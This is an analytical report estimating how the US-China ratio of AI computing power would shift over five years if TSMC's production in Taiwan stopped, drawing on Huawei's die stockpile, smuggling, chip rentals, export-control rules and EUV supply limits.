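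If poor maintenance raised SMIC's defect rate by half, the yield of an Ascend 950 die would fall from 35% to 21%, and Huawei would need almost 70% more wafers to make the same number of chips. That would be expensive, but SMIC could free up the wafers by making fewer phone processors, unless other customers claimed them first. If TSMC stopped production, Xiaomi and Oppo, for example, would need another manufacturer for the in-house phone processors that TSMC makes for them. Huawei would also need one if Patel and colleagues are right that it gets its data-centre CPUs and some networking chips from TSMC through shell companies.

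CXMT is more exposed than SMIC to a cutoff of foreign tools because most of its HBM lines don't exist yet. Expanding from 5,000 wafers a month to 100,000 takes a lot of new equipment. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy some of the most important ones in Japan, including the ones that etch the vertical connections through each die. If Japan stopped selling, China could probably finish the lines for which it already had tools, but the forecasts for 2028 and especially 2030 would look too high. Chinese toolmakers might eventually supply the missing tools. Patel expects China to make DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, but doesn't expect it to make EUV machines in volume by then.

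Physical damage to China's fabs is harder to assess. SMIC's most advanced fabs are in Shanghai, and CXMT's largest plant is inland, in Hefei. The United States could hit both, but attacking cities on the Chinese mainland would be a far greater escalation than fighting around Taiwan. A war limited to Taiwan and the sea around it would probably leave the fabs intact. In that case, Patel points out, China would have a more self-contained chip industry than the rest of the world, where each country makes only part of what a fab needs.

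### If China captured TSMC's fabs

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that China could not jump straight to the technological frontier by seizing TSMC's fabs, because TSMC depends on ASML, Japanese chemicals and American software. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, the paper argues, China would have a strong reason to invade. The Council on Foreign Relations article made much the same case about American machines.

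TSMC's older equipment would be easier to restart. The company's original 7nm process doesn't use EUV, and SMIC's engineers already know how to run DUV machines. With spare parts from SMIC's own stores, they could probably restart some of these lines within a year or so, if nobody had sabotaged them. But this would mainly give China more 7nm wafers, and its AI chipmakers are shorter of memory than of wafers.

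The EUV lines would be far more valuable but far harder to run. An EUV machine makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, which gradually wears out or contaminates parts that only ASML can replace. TSMC has enough of these machines that China could keep some running for a while by stripping others for parts. China would also need TSMC's process engineers, who know the settings for hundreds of steps and might have fled or refused to help. Patel has discussed flying them out in a crisis. If the engineers stayed, a few months of reduced output seems possible, but there is little public evidence.

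China might gain more from seizing the chips already in Taiwan. At the end of 2026, a month of American AI chip supply is about 3 to 4 million H100e. If China captured a month's worth of finished chips in Taiwanese warehouses, it would gain as much computing power as Huawei would produce in three to four years at its 2026 rate. It would probably capture much less, because sellers ship such valuable chips quickly and would try to move them out if they saw an invasion coming.

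Unpackaged processors would be less useful because China would still need HBM to finish them. SK Hynix and Samsung would presumably stop sending HBM to a captured Taiwan, leaving China with CXMT's memory and whatever it could get from Micron's plant there. Nvidia's 2026 chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's do. If captured dies could use the Chinese HBM that Huawei gets in 2026, that memory would support about 330,000 H100e, compared with 120,000 in Huawei's chips. But Blackwell needs HBM3E, which is faster than most of what CXMT makes, so this modest gain would require CXMT to improve its memory or someone to redesign the chip.

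## How much of China's AI compute TSMC made

TSMC made the processors in about three quarters of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Huawei has built hundreds of thousands of AI chips around dies that TSMC was never supposed to make for it, and China has also bought, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes too. TSMC's share of the computing power China added in 2026 was probably closer to 40%, and it should fall again in 2027 because Washington and Beijing are both closing the remaining routes to TSMC-made chips. The premise that China's supply depends on Taiwan much less than America's does is therefore fairly new.

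### Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies

The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies for its Ascend chips, in violation of export controls.

The two figures are reasonably consistent. About 80 dies of this size (665 mm²) fit on a wafer. If 70% of them worked, 2.9 million dies would take around 52,000 wafers, and $500 million would be just under $10,000 per wafer, a believable price for 7nm.

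Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown shows that Huawei used TSMC's dies, but working out how many of its other chips had dies from SMIC requires a calculation.

Each 910C contains two dies. With Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of chips survive packaging, the whole stockpile would make:

2.9 million ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 1.16 million chips

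At 0.76 H100e each, these chips would provide about 880,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's production in 2026. But Huawei also put many of the dies into the older 910B, which needs only one. Patel and colleagues' shipment figures give an idea of how many dies Huawei has used.

| Chips | Number | Dies used, including packaging losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly 910B | 507,000 | 0.63 to 0.95 million |
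| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 1.63 million |
| 2025, 910B | 152,000 | 0.19 million |
| Total | 1.3 million | 2.45 to 2.77 million |

If TSMC made all of those dies, Huawei started 2026 with 130,000 to 450,000 TSMC dies left, enough for 50,000 to 180,000 more 910Cs. But SMIC made some of them, so Huawei had more TSMC dies left than this estimate gives. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. Epoch AI models it as running out in 2026.

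Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take almost 1.1 million dies. It based this forecast on a count of memory, regardless of who made the processors, so the forecast is consistent with a nearly empty stockpile.

The researcher Erich Grunewald estimates that chips with stockpiled TSMC dies will make up less than 5% of the AI compute China acquires in 2026. If China adds about 1.7 million H100e this year, 5% of that is equivalent to about 110,000 910Cs. SMIC would have to make the dies for the other 320,000. At the 18% yield estimated earlier for a die this large, that would take around 4,600 wafers a month, well within SMIC's capacity.

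The stockpile therefore hardly affects what China would lose if TSMC stopped producing. Any dies that remain are already in China. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. If they were right, Huawei could manage without the TSMC dies. If they overestimated SMIC's output, Huawei must have used more of the TSMC dies, and few can be left.

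Huawei's output in 2025 is a poor guide to what SMIC can produce, because Huawei was also using stockpiled TSMC dies. Even if it saved enough of them for every 910C made in 2026, about half of the dies it used in 2025 must have come from TSMC.

### Chinese designers at foreign foundries

Huawei needed a front company to use TSMC, but some other Chinese designers could reportedly go to it openly until last month. US rules introduced in January 2025 required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI processor unless its designer had US approval. A foundry could overcome that presumption by checking the chip's computing power and other specifications. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a source who says some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7nm process before November 19. Reuters could not verify the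 arrangements.

On that date, a new US rule closed this route to Chinese companies. According to the same report, TSMC has ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer obtains a US export licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28nm and 40nm processes if their chips don't need HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, even when a subsidiary in another country places the order. These checks should make it harder to order chips through another intermediary like Sophgo.

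They may also catch the parts that Patel and colleagues believe Huawei still gets from TSMC through shell companies: 5nm server processors and the switches that link the chips in CloudMatrix 384. These parts don't count towards H100e totals, but Huawei can't build large systems without them. If SMIC had to make the switches, it would have fewer wafers for AI processors.

Some Chinese chips come from Samsung, so losing TSMC alone would not have cut off that supply. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance as Samsung customers. Samsung has now also suspended some of its shipments to China, though nobody has confirmed how many.

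Foreign foundries probably made few of the high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies. Huawei and Cambricon, which both seem to rely on SMIC, should account for about 2 million of the 2.12 million high-end chips that DIGITIMES expects from Chinese companies in 2026. If Cambricon met its target, foreign foundries made at most about 120,000 chips for the other designers, or less than 0.1 million H100e. If Cambricon fell well short, the figure could be two or three times as high.

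The new rule also affects phone processors. 박 cites an industry source who expects Washington to license most of them but thinks licensing delays could disrupt production. If phone companies turned to SMIC during those delays, they would compete with AI chipmakers for its wafers.

Beijing may also adopt the ban on foreign foundries that Hsiao describes. *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese commerce ministry was considering the ban, along with limits on exports of advanced AI models and training data. Now that the American rule is in force, a Chinese ban would stop few additional AI chips. But it would keep Chinese designers away from TSMC even if a later US government followed Thompson's recommendation to let them back in.

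### Nvidia's licensed H200s

TSMC also makes Nvidia's H200, which the United States began to license for China this year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for the H200 and weaker chips (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The US government then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

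Beijing then held up the imports. In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. That left them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

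Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to October 25 and had no current plans to send more, but gave no reason.

$2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each, the approximate price of an H100 in 2025. That roughly fits AsiaOne's report that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. But it is far below the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia may not have counted most of those as sold yet, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

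If the number is right, these chips matter more than what remains of Huawei's die stockpile. An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would add 600,000 H100e, about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. The chips already have their HBM and are on Chinese territory. If TSMC's production stopped, Beijing could approve the imports and gain about three quarters of the computing power that the United States would get from new production in the first year, at the low end of the range (0.8 million H100e).

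### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has brought in far more compute than the licences have. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled in through 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

There is no good estimate of how much compute was smuggled in any single year. If the smuggled stock grew as fast as the world's total, about 60% of it, or 400,000 H100e (range roughly 200,000 to 1 million), arrived in 2025. Smuggling may have increased since then. SemiAnalysis's more recent figure of over 2 million H100e is about 1.4 million above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025, but the two groups use different methods, so the difference is only a rough upper estimate of smuggling in 2026.

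The November rule is meant to cut this flow by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government thinks diversion is likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Taiwan was also considering curbs in June. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) notes that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, and that its leaders were uneasy about restricting such a valuable industry.

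Smuggling would shrink if TSMC stopped production, but it probably wouldn't end. Smugglers could still buy used servers from data centres abroad, though they would have to pay much more than they do now, because the owners couldn't replace them.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they were renting around 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. US law already required a licence to ship AI chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the US government restated this in May 2026. But the requirement didn't stop companies from renting, because a company that rented from a foreign data centre never received a chip.

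The November rule applies to the data centre instead. Its owner now needs a licence to use advanced American chips to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

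An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. A Chinese company couldn't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several connected sites, because the limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres.

There is a large exception for recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. ByteDance, for instance, could presumably keep renting chips for TikTok's feed. The same chips can run language models, so enforcement will depend on data centres knowing what their customers do. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

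Some customers have already pulled out. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly $40,000 per chip, that sum would buy fewer than 4,000 chips, so the contract was tiny compared with total rentals. Tencent expects its Hunyuan model to be delayed, while Alibaba is using more of its own chips.

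If TSMC's production were lost, the chips Chinese companies rent would keep running, but the companies might not be able to keep renting them for long. Rents would rise sharply, and according to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The American companies would usually outbid them for scarce compute, even without an export rule.

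### What China would still have to lose

Suppose China makes d units of computing power a year for itself and gets another f from TSMC. If TSMC stopped and nothing replaced it, China would lose this share of its yearly supply:

share lost = f ÷ (d + f)

Excluding rentals, d is about 1 million H100e in 2026 and f is about 0.7 million, so TSMC's share is roughly 40%. Once Huawei has used up its stockpile, smuggling will be the only remaining source of f, as long as the H200 shipments and foundry orders stay blocked. With f at 0.4 million and d unchanged, the share falls to just under 30%. If better enforcement then halved smuggling, the share would fall to about 17%.

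Each of these cuts also lowers China's yearly supply today, from 1.7 million H100e to 1.4 million and then to 1.2 million. But if TSMC stopped, China would be left with about 1 million a year in every case. The controls impose part of the loss early, so China would have a smaller installed stock when TSMC stopped, but also less supply to lose. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see this as the drawback of export controls.

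Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports have the same effect, and so would its proposed foundry ban. Neither does much to raise d in the short run, because Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get.

Most of the AI compute installed in China still runs on processors TSMC made. Of the roughly 1.9 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025, Huawei chips with SMIC dies can account for at most about 0.3 million, and chips from the smaller Chinese designers for another 0.2 million. TSMC made the processors in nearly all the rest. Those chips would keep working if TSMC's production were lost, but China could no longer replace them with new ones of the same kind.

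The picture for new chips in 2026 is more mixed:

| Source of new computing power in 2026 | Middle estimate, in millions of H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Made by TSMC** | **0.7** | **0.3 to 2.1** |
| Huawei chips with stockpiled dies | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Licensed H200s, without those stored in Hong Kong | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Other Chinese designers' chips, including some from Samsung | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
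| **Made in China** | **1.0** | **0.6 to 1.25** |
| Huawei chips with SMIC dies | 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.9 |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| **Added rentals abroad, all made by TSMC** | **0.6** | **0.4 to 1.0** |

The totals differ slightly from the sums of their rows because of rounding. The middle estimates for smuggling and rentals assume the same pace as in 2025. The ranges for Huawei's chips reflect only uncertainty about who made the dies, not the uncertainty about Huawei's total output.

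Even with these wide ranges, China would lose a smaller share of its new supply than America would if TSMC and Taiwan's packaging plants stopped at the end of 2026. American buyers would go without 80% to 94% of the chips they expected in the first year. China would lose at most about a quarter of its new supply in 2027 if smuggling matched the middle estimate, or a little over half if it matched the highest.

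## How the compute ratio would move over five years

If TSMC's production in Taiwan stopped at the start of 2027, the compute ratio a year later would still be close to today's 7, because neither country would add much to its existing compute. By the end of 2031, it could be anywhere from below 1 to about 14, depending on how fast the United States and its allies rebuilt their chip supply and how fast China expanded its own. In the main cases below, China catches up within five years only if American companies get no new chips and Chinese output grows about as fast as in the most optimistic forecasts.

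### What an American recovery would depend on

The first replacement chips would come from existing plants, mainly TSMC's Arizona fab, and packaging would limit their number at least until Amkor's campus opens in early 2028. After that, the United States would need new fabs, or chip designs that suit Samsung's and Intel's processes.

Redesigning a chip is slow even without a crisis. Patel said that designs for TSMC's new 2nm process were more than a year away when he was asked whether AI companies could push Apple out of that capacity. Moving a chip to Samsung or Intel would take at least as long.

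New fabs take years to build and equip, so a half-built one would be much more useful in a crisis than a planned one. The third Arizona fab, which should get its first equipment in September 2027, might start sooner because suppliers could send it tools ordered for Taiwan.

American chips could also improve without a newer process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations use the same process node, yet Patel says Blackwell is about 20 times as fast at running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 when users want quick answers. Much of the gain comes from moving data between chips faster. Designers could keep making such improvements with dies from Arizona, although measuring compute in H100e would leave most of them out.

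### The limit on EUV machines

ASML's production of EUV machines limits how fast anyone can equip leading-edge fabs. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October the company expected demand to exceed even this capacity in both years, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

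Patel's figures show how much AI computing power one machine can support. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3nm, each with 20 EUV layers, or 1.1 million exposures. Memory and a few thousand 5nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so the number of machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips each year is:

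2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4

Patel's rounded figure is 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt of new AI chips a year. The 85 machines ASML plans to make in 2027 could therefore support about 24 gigawatts a year, more than the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. If half of them were in Taiwan, ASML could replace that half in about a year and a half, but its other customers would have to wait for theirs.

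So ASML's output probably wouldn't be the tightest limit at first, because without Taiwan there would be too few finished cleanrooms to put its machines in. Installation would also slow things down, since ASML takes each machine apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then spends many months reassembling and testing it. With TSMC running, Patel expects ASML's output to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029, when demand for AI chips will have outgrown everything else in the supply chain.

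ASML's output could also fall, because its machines contain a lot of chips made in Taiwan. But these chips aren't especially advanced, and 85 machines a year can't need very many of them, so governments could give ASML priority for them. Protecting all of ASML's direct and indirect suppliers would be harder, since Patel says there are more than 10,000.

### Engineers

Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, explained in an earlier interview with Patel why the skills are scarce. A TSMC production recipe comes from years of experiments, and an engineer may know only one step of it, such as etching. Experienced engineers pass this knowledge on to apprentices. Apprentices gradually stopped coming in the United States, and Taiwan trained apprentices instead.

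The same interview offers some evidence that people can take these skills with them. Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's top researchers, left for Samsung with a group of colleagues after losing a contest to lead research and development. Samsung then won back a large part of Apple's business. Liang later moved to SMIC, which also caught up quickly.

Evacuating thousands of engineers from Taiwan may help less than Liang's example suggests, because his teams joined companies that already had working fabs. Chipmakers have also compartmentalised their knowledge since then, so each engineer knows less of the whole process. Patel thinks rebuilding TSMC's capacity in Arizona would take a long time even with all of its process engineers there.

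### Materials from China

American fabs would also need Chinese materials. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) describes a Semiconductor Industry Association study of the roughly $27 billion American chipmakers spend each year on equipment and materials. Companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95% of these goods but make only 68% in those regions. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% originates in China.

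Even five percent can be hard to manage, because a fab needs every ingredient, however cheap. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) points out that a specialty gas and chemical industry worth about $5 billion supports a chip industry worth $1 trillion. For example, fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit tungsten in the tiny contacts between transistors and wiring. The gas was still available in July, but China controls exports of its raw material, according to *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026). The paper estimates that qualifying a new source takes 18 to 24 months.

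Rare earths could also hold up equipment makers. The stages in an EUV machine need powerful motors because they accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* reports that China makes close to 90% of the world's permanent magnets and refines more than 90% of its rare earths, and forecasts that most new projects elsewhere will reach scale only around 2035. TSMC has already asked its suppliers for motors without Chinese magnets, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets*.

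Beijing restricted mineral exports in 2025 in retaliation for American tariffs, so it would very probably do so again in a war. It would have no such reason after an earthquake. If fabs in Arizona and South Korea ran out of a Chinese material before they had qualified a replacement, they could lose up to two years. AEI considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic but thinks that reserves and second suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. Building a whole new industry would take far longer. China took 15 years to build its chipmaking gas industry, according to ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*.

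### Published estimates of the time needed

Forum discussions of how soon advanced AI will arrive sometimes cite a figure of 20 months, which comes from a report's estimate of how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. Replacing TSMC's output would be much harder than catching up with its technology.

Twenty months is a reasonable estimate of how long the first substitute chips would take. Redesigning a chip for another foundry takes at least a year. Making the masks, running the first wafers, packaging the chips and testing them could easily take another six to nine months.

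That estimate is too short for volume production. Even by TrendForce's generous count, Samsung and Intel together had only 31% of advanced capacity in late 2025. Even if both companies dropped all their other customers, they would replace less than half of TSMC's advanced wafers. The rest would have to come from new fabs, which take two to three years to build and longer to reach full output. Three to five years is a better guess for a large recovery, and even that recovery would fall well short of TSMC's former growth.

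A gloomier forecast from 2022, also cited on forums, was that the world's microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. TSMC's Arizona fab hadn't made any chips then. It now produces in volume, and Samsung and Intel both sell 2nm-class products, so a collapse on that scale looks very unlikely unless the war also destroyed fabs in other countries.

### Assumptions for a projection

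The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast, and assume that TSMC's production in Taiwan stops at the start of 2027. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. With 2.5-fold growth, it would have 50 million a year later. The United States would hold 72% of that, or 36 million, and China 10%, or 5 million, for a starting ratio of 7.2.

| New supply, in millions of H100e | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
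|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: no additions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US: small supply that grows | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| US: fast recovery | 10 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| China: slow ramp | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| China: fast ramp | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 25 |

The case with no American additions is a lower bound, since the Arizona fab alone would probably produce some chips. In the other two cases, the 2027 figures include finished chips held outside Taiwan, so supply grows slowly in 2028.

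The American figures for 2030 are based on Patel's guess that Samsung and Intel could supply 10 to 20 gigawatts a year. The small case uses 10 gigawatts at today's average of 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt. The fast case uses 20 gigawatts at 2.5 million per gigawatt, because newer chips get more computing power from the same electricity. That improvement is reasonable, since Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. The fast case still depends on many other conditions, including enough packaging and a steady supply of materials.

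China's slow ramp stays close to Epoch AI's median forecast for Huawei's output using Chinese memory, plus a small allowance for other designers and for chips that don't need HBM. The fast ramp reaches 15 million H100e in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) argues for fast growth and expects China's several hundred DUV machines to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. But memory is so scarce that more dies alone would add little compute.

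The ramps leave out smuggled and rented chips, which would be scarce after the loss. The 2031 figures extrapolate each trend and are the least certain.

Finally, every chip lasts six years, so retirements remove about 6% of the opening stock in three years and 38% in five. For example, with a small American supply and a slow Chinese ramp, the ratio at the end of 2029 is:

(34 + 4 + 6 + 10) ÷ (4.7 + 1 + 1.5 + 2) = 5.9

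Here 34 and 4.7 million H100e are what remains of the opening stocks.

### The ratio after one, three and five years

| US supply | Chinese ramp | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.5 | Not by 2031 |
| None | Fast | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | Early 2031 |
| Small, growing | Slow | 6.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | Not by 2031 |
| Small, growing | Fast | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | Not by 2031 |
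| Fast recovery | Slow | 7.7 | 9.7 | 14 | Not by 2031 |
| Fast recovery | Fast | 7.7 | 6.3 | 3.8 | Not by 2031 |

Losing TSMC's production would not by itself bring China close to parity. With a small American supply and slow growth in Chinese production, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall from 7.2 to 5.3 over five years, while the absolute American lead would roughly double, from 31 million to 63 million H100e. If the United States recovered quickly and China didn't speed up, the ratio would rise to almost twice its starting value.

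China gains the decisive advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues fear only if its supply grows fast and the American failure to rebuild is complete and lasting. If the United States has a small supply, China comes close to matching it in total compute by the end of 2031 and is adding more each year. China would catch up around the end of 2032 if it added 35 million H100e that year and the United States added 25 million.

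Some of these combinations are more likely than others, because whatever stopped TSMC would affect both countries' recoveries. In a war, Beijing would probably withhold minerals, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would probably cut off Chinese fabs, which suggests a small American supply and a slow Chinese ramp. After an earthquake, both countries could keep buying equipment and materials, so fast growth on both sides would be more plausible. The ratio at the end of 2031 is 5.3 in the first combination and 3.8 in the second. A war could still produce a worse result for the United States if American fabs ran short of materials while China kept making chips with stockpiled tools.

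### Compared with a world that keeps TSMC

How much the loss would hurt the United States depends on where the ratio would have gone without it. Rhodium Group's scenarios run to 2030, so the table gives the projection for the end of that year. The third row is a simple alternative baseline in which the American stock doubles every year, which is slower than today's growth, and China adds 0.5 million H100e of foreign-made chips a year to its own output.

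| Ratio in 2030 | Slow Chinese ramp | Fast Chinese ramp |
|---|---|---|
| No loss, looser controls (Rhodium Group) | 5 | 3 |
| No loss, strict controls (Rhodium Group) | 17 | 5 |
| No loss, US stock doubles every year | about 40 | about 18 |
| Loss, no US additions | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Loss, small US supply | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Loss, fast US recovery | 12 | 4.7 |

Compared with Rhodium Group's scenario of looser export controls, losing TSMC's production hardly changes the compute ratio if a small American supply survives. A fast recovery would even leave the United States further ahead than if TSMC had kept running. This is because looser controls let Chinese companies rent large numbers of American chips, and the projection assumes that they would lose that access along with new supplies.

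If a small supply of chips survives, the ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2030 would be only about a seventh or an eighth of what it would have been under the doubling baseline.

The two baselines differ so much because they imply very different Chinese output. If the American stock doubled every year, it would reach 576 million H100e by the end of 2030. China would then need 115 million H100e for the ratio to be 5, as in Rhodium Group's scenario with strict controls and fast Chinese production. That is about four times what the fast ramp provides. Rhodium Group must therefore expect either much more Chinese production than in Epoch AI's optimistic case or much slower American growth.

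The doubling baseline fits Epoch AI's forecasts better. It has the United States adding 72 million H100e in 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million worldwide. If those forecasts are roughly right, the loss of TSMC's production would be a large relative gain for China even in cases where the ratio stays near today's level.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one assumption in the United States' favour and gives the number by which the ratio is multiplied.

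| Change | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supply: from none to a fast recovery | 1.3 | 2.6 | 9 |
| US supply: from small to a fast recovery | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Chinese ramp: from fast to slow | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| China's opening stock: from 7.2 million to 3.6 million H100e | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In the first year, the largest uncertainty is how much computing power China already has. The high estimate, 7.2 million H100e, corresponds to ChinaTalk's, which includes rented chips and gives a ratio of 5. The low estimate, 3.6 million, adds the 1.7 million that China probably acquired in 2026 to the 1.9 million it had at the end of 2025. If Nanos and colleagues are right about smuggling, the chips inside China amount to at least 4.5 million H100e, close to the 5 million in the projection.

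After five years, the stock of chips each country started with hardly affects the ratio. Differences in the American recovery produce the widest range of outcomes, but mostly because one case assumes no new American chips. If even a small supply survives, which seems very likely unless memory also runs out, the ratio depends more on how fast China increases production than on how fast the US recovers. CXMT's HBM production could therefore affect the ratio in 2031 more than the construction schedule in Arizona.

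### If South Korean memory is also lost

A war that stopped memory production in South Korea would hold back the American recovery even where fabs and packaging plants survived. The war could also halt much of Micron's production. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 170,000 wafers of memory, so chips for just 2 gigawatts a year would need some 28,000 a month.

If this delays the small American supply by two years, the United States adds nothing in 2027 or 2028, then 4, 6 and 10 million H100e over the next three years. With a slow Chinese ramp, the ratio falls to 4.1 by the end of 2029 and 2.9 by the end of 2031. With a fast ramp, it falls to 2.7 and 0.8 on those dates, and China catches up with the United States in mid-2031.

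The fast ramp is hard to believe in this case because it depends on equipment that Japan would probably stop selling. Even so, the memory lines China already has would affect the ratio much more than before, because the American recovery depends on South Korean memory.

### If chips wear out faster

If chips lasted three years instead of six, every chip installed before 2027 would be out of use by the end of 2029. The ratio would then depend entirely on what each country had added since the loss.

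With a small American supply, the ratio of American to Chinese compute at the end of 2029 would be 4.4 if China's ramp were slow and 2.1 if it were fast. Two years later, it would be 5.0 with the slow ramp and 1.0, or parity, with the fast one. If the United States added nothing, China would overtake it during 2029 even with a slow ramp. With a fast American recovery and a slow Chinese ramp, the 2031 ratio would be 17 instead of 14 if chips wore out faster, because the United States could replace its old chips more quickly than China could.

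Companies are unlikely to retire chips after three years in a shortage. According to Patel, some AI companies have signed contracts to rent H100s for two to three more years at up to $2.40 an hour, although owning and running one costs about $1.40 an hour when spread over five years. But spare parts might be harder to get, since many also come from Taiwan.

### If the loss comes in 2029

The US would start with a larger lead if TSMC's production were lost later. If the American stock doubled in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach 144 million H100e by the start of 2029. China would have about 8.5 million with a slow ramp or 9.5 million with a fast one, so the US would start with 17 or 15 times as much compute as China.

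The table compares the ratio three years after each loss. For the 2029 loss, the small American supply is 10, 15 and 20 million H100e a year, assuming Arizona's 3nm fab and Amkor's packaging plant are running by then.

| US supply | Chinese ramp | Three years after a 2027 loss | Three years after a 2029 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| None | Fast | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Small, growing | Slow | 5.9 | 11 |
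| Small, growing | Fast | 3.8 | 3.3 |

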